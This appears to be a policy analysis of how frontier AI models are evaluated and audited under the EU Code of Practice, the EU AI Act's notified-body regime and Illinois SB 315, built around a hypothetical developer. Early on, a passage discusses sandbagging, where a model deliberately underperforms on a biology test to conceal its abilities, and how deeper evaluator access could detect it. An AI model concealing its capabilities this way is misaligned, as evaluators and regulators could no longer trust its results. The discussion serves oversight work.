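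The terms "adequate" and "appropriate" are vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make them more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). They considered model access, information about the model and time separately, then combined the three into access levels, each matched to a standard in the code.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the code |
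|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its reasoning, switch off filters, use versions without safety training | Outline of training topics, settings and safeguards; statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also detailed methods of internal tests and non-public settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
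| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The levels matter most when a model might hide what it can do. Suppose Larkfield's model scores badly on a biology test. An evaluator with AL1 can read the model's reasoning for signs that it failed deliberately, but may not find any even if it did. With AL2, the evaluator can also retrain the model on biology problems to see whether a hidden ability appears. With AL3, it can also search the model's internal states for signs of concealment. This is a practical problem. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's warning that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. However, each higher level gives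 evaluators more information that a competitor could use or an attacker could steal.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as clearly within companies' reach. They matched the levels to the code's standards themselves, and they acknowledge that the code allows other interpretations. Theirs may be generous to developers, since one of the code's recitals states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. A developer with a much more capable model would struggle to defend AL1.

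Companies have often given outside evaluators less time than AL1 calls for. Evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out after the Act's duties began to apply but before the Commission could enforce them. The researchers found no company that appeared to have given more than 20 business days, although xAI says it gave more than five weeks.

The public evidence for 2026 does not settle whether signatories have improved. Evaluators were complaining of short testing windows in July, and METR did not spend its eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn testing a new model for each systemic risk. Model Reports should contain the answer, since signatories must describe the access and resources they gave evaluators, but those reports go to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce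 systemic risk. A summary must cover the results and the safeguards in broad terms, but it does not have to name the evaluators or say how long they worked, so the public learns this only if the company or the evaluator chooses to disclose it.

### What "independent external" means

The safety chapter's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies to help ensure this. Who qualifies depends largely on what counts as "dependence", which the glossary does not define.

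Larkfield pays a security firm €400,000 to test whether its model can help hackers. Payment alone probably doesn't make the firm financially dependent on Larkfield. If it did, only volunteers and grant-funded groups could qualify, and the drafters could easily have written that. It is more natural to read the code as treating a firm as dependent if it could not comfortably afford to lose Larkfield's business. A global consultancy would pass this test, but a firm that earns €800,000 a year, half of it from this contract, should fail. The code sets no percentage at which dependence begins, however, and Larkfield is the first to judge whether a firm is dependent.

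Using Larkfield's model and computing power for free cannot in itself disqualify an evaluator that takes no fee, because the code obliges Larkfield to supply both. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because specialist evaluators rely on developers for access and Appendix 3.5 does not oblige Larkfield to invite an evaluator back for the next model. A strict reading would exclude nearly every specialist evaluator, which the drafters can hardly have intended. A workable reading would exclude an evaluator only if its reliance let Larkfield influence its findings, for instance because all its other projects ran on Larkfield's free computing power.

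The definition is weakest on shared funders. A foundation might provide 60 per cent of an evaluator's budget and also own shares in Larkfield. The evaluator would then depend on the foundation, but the definition covers only dependence on Larkfield, its subsidiaries and its associates. In company accounts, an associate is usually a firm in which the company has a significant stake, so the term would not normally cover Larkfield's own investors. The evaluator would probably meet the definition unless Larkfield used the foundation to influence the evaluator's conclusions. A good conflict-of-interest policy would require disclosure of the connection, but the code does not specify what a suitable policy contains.

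The Commission applies a broader test to the experts it appoints to evaluate models for it. Its July regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, as well as contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Work for Larkfield's competitors therefore counts, which it does not under the code. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, objected that the draft overlooked research funding and free computing, and that the Commission had only to consider the listed factors. He noted that the European Medicines Agency looks back three years and the European Food Safety Authority five. The final version added a declaration of interests. The EU has looser rules for evaluators chosen by the developer than for those chosen by the Commission, although the developer has more reason to prefer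 a friendly evaluator.

### Releasing a model without an outside evaluator

A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from immaterial differences, on quick tests of general ability and of the risk in question. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could lead to harm.

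This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but the reference model need not have had an outside evaluation itself. A model from before July 2025 may never have had one, and a later model may have gone through the full assessment without one because its developer could not find an evaluator.

The other exception applies if the developer fails to appoint a qualified independent evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such efforts, so other kinds of search may also qualify. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If no outside evaluator took part, its Model Report must justify using the exception. The developer doesn't have to wait, search again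 or ask the AI Office for permission.

Larkfield could use both exceptions for one model. Suppose it has trained last year's model further on biological data. The new version is no better in general, or at hacking, acting on its own or persuading people, so last year's model serves as the reference for three of the four risks. But the new version is clearly better at biology, so Larkfield needs an evaluator for that risk.

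Larkfield plans to release the model in June. In January it publishes a call, open for 20 business days, and writes to every biology evaluator it knows. It offers a normal fee, 20 business days of testing in April, a version of the model without safeguards and the right to publish the findings. Three organisations reply, but Larkfield appoints none of them. One is a well-known evaluator with no free staff until September. Another is a university virology group that has never tested a model and cannot store one securely. The last is a capable consultancy, but Larkfield owns a third of it and provides most of its income.

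Larkfield's own tests put the model just below the level of biological risk that its framework treats as unacceptable. Because nobody outside the company has checked those tests, Larkfield widens its safety margin and treats the model as if it had reached that level. It strengthens the filters and restricts advanced biology functions to laboratories it has vetted. It explains these decisions in its Model Report and releases the model in June. Larkfield has complied with the code without outside testing, but it must still give independent evaluators access after release, because the failed-search exception does not extend to Measure 3.5.

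The AI Office might not learn about Larkfield's failed search for outside evaluators until after the release. If the Office believes Larkfield is acting in good faith, Larkfield may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not include the justification for the failed search.

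The reporting rules also have a gap. The duty to appoint evaluators applies to each risk separately, but the duty to justify their absence applies only if "no independent external evaluator was involved". If Larkfield had hired a hacking specialist but no biologist, it could argue that it did not have to justify the biologist's absence. The code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing risk, which would count against this argument. The AI Office could also request the missing explanation.

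Small changes to the story would make Larkfield's search inadequate, although the code does not list grounds for rejecting one. A call in late April for tests in May would not be early. If Larkfield had offered evaluators only five days with the public version of the model, it could not rely on their refusals, because the code entitles them to more. The search would also be inadequate if Larkfield had required one organisation to cover all four risks when it needed help with one, or had posted a notice on its own website without sending it to the obvious candidates. If the virology group had offered to work with an experienced testing firm on Larkfield's secure computers, Larkfield would have needed a good reason to refuse.

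The case is harder if the evaluator has no free staff until September. The code does not require Larkfield to postpone the release by three months, but Larkfield might have secured a place if it had asked the previous autumn. What counts as "early" should therefore depend on how far ahead evaluators are booked.

### Interface's proposals and the case for leaving room

The think tank interface proposed a similar exception before the code was final. Its paper *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if the developer could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search, the same length as the code's twenty business days. Under that proposal the developer would have to show that it could find nobody qualified, while under the code it has to show that it failed to appoint anybody, which can happen because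 of a disagreement over fees, access or publication.

Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity, but the code contains no such scheme. Accreditation would make it much easier for the AI Office to test a developer's claim. If four biology evaluators were accredited, for example, the office could ask each of them what Larkfield had offered. Larkfield would also no longer make the first judgement about "dependence". Soder and Oueslati's third proposal was public funding, through grants and competitions, to help a market develop.

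Advocates of a firm duty to use outside evaluators argued mainly that profit motives and conflicts of interest make a company's tests of its own models unreliable, especially when the testers can largely choose their own methods. They noted that the EU already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and that small businesses building on a large model have little bargaining power to demand assurance from its developer. They also expected a firm duty to give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. These are good reasons for making outside assessment the default, but they do not establish how quickly the supply of evaluators would grow, and it takes years to train a biologist who can also test frontier models.

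That delay is the best argument for giving developers some flexibility. It is better for a developer to admit openly that no outsider has tested its model, and then apply stricter safeguards, than to obtain a worthless report from an inadequate firm.

Uuk describes the pool of qualified candidates for the Commission's own experts as very limited, and proposes temporarily looser conflict-of-interest rules for them. Until August 2028, past ties to AI companies would not disqualify anyone, so industry specialists could move straight into evaluation. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would rule an expert out. He would ban current ties from the start, along with taking a job at a provider within a year of the appointment. He also proposes training, funding and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office.

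The code's failed-search exception has no end date. The drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, so the summer of 2027 would be a natural time to add an end date. The Commission could count how often signatories had used the exception, and for which risks, before deciding how soon it should end.

### The AI Office's capacity to check

Developers choose their own evaluators and judge their own searches for them, so only the AI Office is placed to check those choices. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. If 15 providers were covered and the safety team did nothing else, it would have between two and three people for each provider to read the Model Reports, follow new risks and judge whether a biology evaluator in another country was competent and independent. The code's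 drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who will support the Office's work on model testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when a provider's documents are insufficient or when the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. This would be the most direct check on a doubtful search for evaluators, since the Office could supply the evaluation that the developer had failed to arrange. But the Office's experts would come from the same small pool, and any who were free to work for it in June might also have been free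 to work for Larkfield in April.

More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office relies for enforcement on definitions that providers partly set themselves. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An outside evaluator working to Larkfield's definition of unacceptable biological risk could do everything correctly without examining whether that definition is adequate.

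Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the handful of providers with the most capable models because it has so few enforcement staff. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would require far more people than the Office now has. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

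## The EU AI Act's notified bodies for high-risk systems

Under the Code of Practice, a developer decides for itself whether its evaluator is qualified. The EU AI Act instead requires certain products that contain AI to be assessed by a notified body. A public authority must check that body's competence and independence before it starts work. A certificate from anyone else is not valid, however good the assessor is. This prevents a developer from calling an inadequate firm qualified, but these products cannot be assessed until the authorities have designated a notified body.

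The rules cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. These are finished systems with a defined purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants, not the general-purpose models they may run on. In July 2026, before the rules took effect, legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

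### Which systems need a notified body

Many high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedure that applies to each type of system. The four researchers work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names. The table combines their results with the July amendments. The harmonised standards it mentions are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

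| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | The provider itself |
| Biometrics: remote identification, sorting people into categories, recognising emotions | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Products such as medical devices and lifts, or their safety components, where product law requires an outside assessment | A notified body, unless product law lets the maker rely on harmonised standards and the maker also applies standards that cover all the AI requirements |
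| Vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Whoever the sector's own law specifies |

Larkfield needs a notified body to check its X-ray program because EU medical-device law requires one for nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. If it sold a program for ranking job applicants, it would do the check itself.

Under the product route, an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product around it already needed an outside assessor, and most of the product laws predate the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its legal class. They give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no notified body even when a wrong answer from the software could kill a patient. The AI in those devices is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Gaps like this reduce the demand for assessors by leaving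 dangerous systems unassessed.

The July amendments reduced demand further. They moved machinery to its own regime and excluded AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

Late standards increase demand for notified bodies. A biometrics company can assess its own system only if it applies the standards in full, so it needs a notified body until the standards are available. The same is true of a manufacturer whose product law would otherwise allow self-assessment. Demand will therefore be highest in the early years, when there are the fewest notified bodies.

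### From national authority to public list

Each member state must first appoint a notifying authority, which decides which organisations may assess AI systems and then monitors those organisations, but does not assess systems itself. In Germany this authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Its *Notification* explains that only bodies that have passed the authority's check may perform conformity assessments under the Act.

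Suppose a German testing company, which already certifies X-ray machines, wants to assess Larkfield's program. It applies to the German authority and specifies which systems it wants to assess, using a list of 22 codes that the July regulation added to the Act. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to the underlying technology. The company will need the code for medical devices and, because Larkfield's program is based on a general-purpose model, the code for systems of that kind. The code for machine learning on images excludes them. A firm with years of experience in image-reading software could therefore be unable to assess Larkfield's program until it had shown that it also understood the newer technology. This protects Larkfield's customers, but it also means that a count of all notified bodies will overstate the number available for any one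 product.

The authority then checks the company's competence and independence. It may notify only bodies that satisfy Article 31 of the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024). If the company passes, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the company can start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list, as the European Commission's *Article 35* sets out.

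The authority continues to supervise the company after this. Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024) requires the company to report the certificates it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. If one body refused Larkfield a certificate and Larkfield then went to a more lenient body, a regulator would have a record of the first refusal. The Code of Practice has no equivalent reporting requirement.

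### Independence, staff and liability

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting that compromises their judgement. These rules are much stricter than the test for evaluators of general-purpose models, which covers only dependence on the company under assessment and its affiliates. Goodfire might have trouble meeting Article 31's requirements because a competitor of its client had invested in it.

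However, the Act does not prevent the provider from paying the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It may use subcontractors if the provider agrees, but it must have enough expertise to judge their work and remains responsible for it. This prevents a firm from being lead auditor in name only, which Brundage and colleagues worried about. It also makes it harder for a traditional testing company to enter the field by borrowing a few AI specialists, whom other employers may want just as much.

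The notified body must also carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. A certificate doesn't transfer Larkfield's liability to the assessor. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that a product can pass the procedure and still break mandatory safety requirements, and that CE marking doesn't protect them from product liability claims.

Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence, though not the only one. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that tests assessors against international standards. EN ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products, while EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers those that audit management systems. A body accredited only to the second standard has not shown that it can assess a technical system. The association of European accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC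 17065 for the AI Act's own procedure, which covers both the system and the company's quality management. This preference is not binding, but it gives national authorities a common starting point.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements suit AI well overall. Their employer accredits such bodies, which gives them a reason to favor accreditation, but they criticize much else in the Act. A general standard for certifiers still leaves open how much an assessor needs to know about AI. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and the procedure for designating them.

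In return for meeting these conditions, notified bodies get legal rights that frontier evaluators lack. The Act lets them examine training and test data, and run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means fail, they can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, so the testing company would not need Larkfield's goodwill to see the model.

### How many authorities and bodies exist

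Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices systems already on sale. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's unofficial tracker listed nine states that had named both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, had draft laws or partial appointments. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

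According to Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website, the European Parliament's research service found in March 2026 that 8 of the 27 EU member states appeared on the Commission's list of single points of contact. These contacts are market surveillance authorities, so the figure measures general progress on supervision, not progress on designating assessors.

Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, which probably brings the total to ten. Denmark's status is less clear. The tracker cites a Danish law that appointed the Agency for Digital Government to both roles in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report from August 2026, describes the country as still without a national supervisor.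 The report is mainly about the lack of a way to complain, so the two sources may be describing different duties.

A testing company has to apply in the country where it is established, so ten authorities may not be enough, even though a certificate from one member state is valid throughout the EU. A French company, for example, must wait for France's authority even if Malta's has no applications to assess. An authority that exists in law may also not be ready to assess applications. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires states to give their authorities adequate money, technology and permanent expert staff, but notified bodies will be trying to hire the same AI specialists.

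Team-NB is an association of notified bodies that certify medical devices (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). After legislators had settled on the new dates, it wrote that designation under the AI Act could not begin until further implementing measures were in place at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, no medical-device body had an AI Act designation when Team-NB wrote, about five years after the Commission published its first draft of the Act in April 2021.

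The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, also relies on notified bodies and has the same problem. Its rules on designating them took effect on 11 June 2026, and member states are supposed to strive to have enough by 11 December. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) reports that the Commission's database still listed none on 8 September and that designating each body takes months.

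### What the July regulation changed

The high-risk rules will now apply to biometrics and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including Larkfield's X-ray program, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The law's recitals, which give the reasons for it, attribute the postponement mainly to missing standards. Recital 2 also mentions delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment frameworks. Recital 40, which justifies the new dates, cites late standards, specifications and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities. Neither recital states that there are too few notified bodies. The European Commission's proposal was more direct, listing delays in designating these bodies among the problems that companies and others had raised. The late appointment of authorities contributes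 to those delays, since no body can qualify until an authority exists to designate it. Still, a shortage of assessors does not fully explain the postponement.

The regulation also makes designation easier. A testing company can be designated under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, through a single application and assessment if that product law provides for a joint procedure. If it works under several product laws, it needs to apply only once for the AI Act. Existing notified bodies can reuse their documents and certificates.

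Existing notified bodies may assess AI in their own sector before they are designated under the AI Act, provided an authority has already checked their independence, integrity, competence and staffing against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must also apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

Recital 18 describes this concession as a power that lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin. On that reading, existing bodies could assess AI only while nobody needs the assessment, which would be strange. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Since an article prevails over a recital, a body that applies in time can probably keep working while its application is pending. A cautious authority might disagree, and manufacturers would want this settled before choosing an assessor.

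Other amendments increase the notified bodies' work. Under the original Act, some products could pass without any check of the maker's quality management, because the relevant product law did not require one. Jacobs and colleagues considered this a serious flaw. An AI system can change as it learns, or behave in ways that a single inspection did not reveal, so an assessor needs to know how the company will notice and respond. The Commission proposed to add the check, but would also have dropped the provisions that guaranteed an examination of the system itself, so a notified body could sometimes have approved an AI product by auditing only the company.

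The final text avoids both errors by requiring an assessment of the company's quality management, with continuing surveillance, while keeping the examination of the system. This clearly improves substantive compliance, but each product will take more of an assessor's time, and the work will continue after the certificate is issued.

If a company such as Larkfield builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment before sale. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the company pays the fee. This would apply to Larkfield if it developed an emotion-recognition system and could not rely on standards. The arrangement excludes regulated products, so Larkfield would still hire its own notified body for the X-ray program.

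### The medical-device precedent

Team-NB thinks the extra year is too short. It points out that legislators let almost two years pass largely without enabling national designation procedures. If those procedures start in early 2027, the remaining time must cover both the designation of notified bodies and the assessment of every AI medical device that needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline and, unless policy changes, expects implementation to fail for medical devices. It had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*).

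Team-NB's members have an interest in this argument, because they would benefit from quicker designation and from a rule that carried their existing status over to AI. But they also know best how long the procedure takes. The start date is the weakest part of the forecast, because Germany now has its national law and might begin sooner.

The best evidence in Team-NB's favour comes from the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which made all existing notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. They could apply from November 2017. The first to qualify, the British certifier BSI, did so fourteen months later, in January 2019. About 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the regulation took effect, and 36 by late 2022. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had filed about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. Getting a certificate commonly took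 13 to 18 months.

Legislators moved the deadlines three times. A correction in December 2019 gave some lower-risk devices until May 2024. In April 2020, because of the pandemic, they postponed the whole regulation by a year, to May 2021. In March 2023, with thousands of applications still waiting, they allowed older devices to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk.

If the AI Act followed the same timetable from February 2027, the first notified body would qualify in April 2028. Even a manufacturer that applied immediately and waited only 13 months would receive its certificate in May 2029, nine months after the deadline.

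The real timetable should be shorter. The pandemic slowed inspections of medical-device bodies, and each designation involved a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other member states, which the AI Act does not require. Many applicants will also be established organisations that have already passed a strict check. But they would need to work much faster than last time, assessing a technology that many of them hardly know, possibly without finished standards. Team-NB's warning is credible even allowing for its self-interest.

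### Postponement as a response to scarce assessors

When there are too few assessors, a strict rule like this one leaves legislators with a hard choice. Keeping the original dates might have left manufacturers of useful medical devices with no lawful way to sell them, and patients would have suffered for governments' failures. Lowering the standard for notified bodies would have produced certificates of little value. Postponement avoids both problems, and at least anyone can see that the requirement is not yet in force.

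The delay also creates an exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model afterwards with no AI Act assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If Larkfield launches its X-ray program in July 2028, the program will need only its ordinary medical-device certificate, but if it launches in September, the program will also need the AI assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a version for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. For private clinics, the exemption has no end date. It may not last long for a program that Larkfield regularly retrains, but it gives every company a reason to launch before the assessors are ready.

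Postponing the deadlines can also prolong the shortage. A testing company that hired AI specialists in 2025 to meet the original dates now has to pay them for longer before the work becomes compulsory. Its competitors, having seen one deadline move, may put off hiring until they are sure of the next.

The 2023 extension for medical devices dealt with part of this problem. To get the extra time, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract by that September, which gave notified bodies firm orders on which to base their hiring. The July regulation requires existing notified bodies to apply by January 2028 but imposes no requirement on the companies that will need them. A company that makes AI products can therefore do nothing until 2028 and still get the full delay.

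Biometrics will be the first test, because its deadline comes eight months before the one for products. No earlier product law has qualified assessors for biometrics, so the temporary power for existing notified bodies does not help. If the standards are ready by December 2027, most companies can assess their own systems, and the shortage may hardly affect them. If neither the standards nor the notified bodies are ready, a company with a new emotion-recognition system will be unable to sell it lawfully, and legislators will face strong pressure to postpone the deadline again.

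## Illinois's annual audit of frontier developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer chooses its own auditor, and nobody has to approve the auditor before it starts work. A shortage of approved assessors therefore cannot delay the audits, as a shortage of notified bodies could delay assessments in the EU. But a shortage of qualified auditors could lower the quality of the audits.

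Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports that it builds on laws in California and New York, and that lawmakers think the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. New York's RAISE Act requires the same description. Neither law requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation.

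### Which companies need an auditor, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier developers need an auditor. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, objected that audits would burden companies with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold excludes most such companies for now, though Kudon also argued that $500 million will soon be a modest sum in this industry.

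The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. If a company already has a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it will qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until about 1 April to hire an auditor. That is a short time to find one, and the good auditors may already be busy.

The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report. On a generous reading, Larkfield could sign a contract in December 2028 and receive its first report in summer 2029. Some delay is sensible, because the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, and an audit that month would have almost nothing to check.

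### What the auditor examines and may see

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, although some law firms' summaries describe it as covering the whole Act. The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. If Larkfield hid an incident from the state, it would break the law, but the auditor would have to record this only if hiding the incident also broke a duty in Section 10, such as Larkfield's duty to follow its own framework.

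A developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit relatively modest because it checks a company against its own promises and not the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The law firm Cooley expects more of the audit, and its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) advises companies that they will have to substantiate their judgements about catastrophic risk and show that their safeguards work.

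The Act's text gives Cooley some support. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Larkfield has announced that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 has a reason to find out whether that is true. But the auditor could instead use the company's own test reports to judge whether Larkfield had reasonable grounds for the statement, so the Act allows technical testing but does not require it.

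The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. This provision does not mention the model, the company's computer systems or interviews with staff. The word "materials" more naturally suggests documents, though an auditor could argue that it covers the model. The EU's Code of Practice is clearer, since it provides for access to the model itself.

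Larkfield may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Such limits are reasonable for instructions that would help someone make a weapon, but if Larkfield applied them to everything, the auditor could have no record to support its conclusions.

### The signed report and its readers

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations and give any recommendations for improving compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor lists everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report, as Brundage and colleagues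 had proposed for AI audits in general.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

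DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through litigation. Ordinarily, though, the developer decides how much of the report its regulator sees. METR's terms with Anthropic let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The Act gives auditors no such right, and a developer could forbid such statements in its confidentiality terms.

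Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that has no audit, publishes no report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its turnover. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

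A critical report carries no penalty in itself, but Cooley warns that it could guide regulators and become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer thus takes a legal risk by hiring a thorough auditor. Cooley also says a rigorous audit can reassure investors and customers and find weaknesses in a company's risk management before they lead to enforcement or litigation.

### Whether one hired specialist is enough

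The first version of the bill had much looser rules. In committee on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Amendments the following week clarified who may conduct the audits. Schweikert reports that the suggestions came from the emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, one of the companies the bill was meant to cover.

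An auditor must now have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

A general audit firm is a harder case. Suppose an accounting firm has checked the security controls of banks and hospitals for twenty years. In November 2027 it contracts with one specialist, who used to test models for biological risk at a developer, and in January it bids for Larkfield's audit. The specialist doesn't have to be an employee. The Act refers to "individuals", but one specialist may be enough because courts often read a plural in a statute as including the singular. The firm would have more trouble showing "experience", since two months with a specialist on contract and no finished work barely counts. If the two had completed several assessments together over a year, the firm would probably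 meet this part of the test.

The auditor would still have to be competent to perform the audit as a whole, and that depends on what the audit involves. One specialist may be enough to help experienced auditors understand committee minutes and access logs, but could not be expected to rerun tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control alone. The competence requirement therefore becomes easier to meet as the audit becomes shallower, and Larkfield and its auditor agree on the depth between themselves.

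The wording has two other gaps. The firm must have experience of hiring experts, but those experts do not have to work on this audit. Their expertise also does not have to match the risk, so a hacking specialist could be the only technical person on an audit mainly about biological risks. The list of personnel in the audit report should at least allow a well-informed reader to notice these problems.

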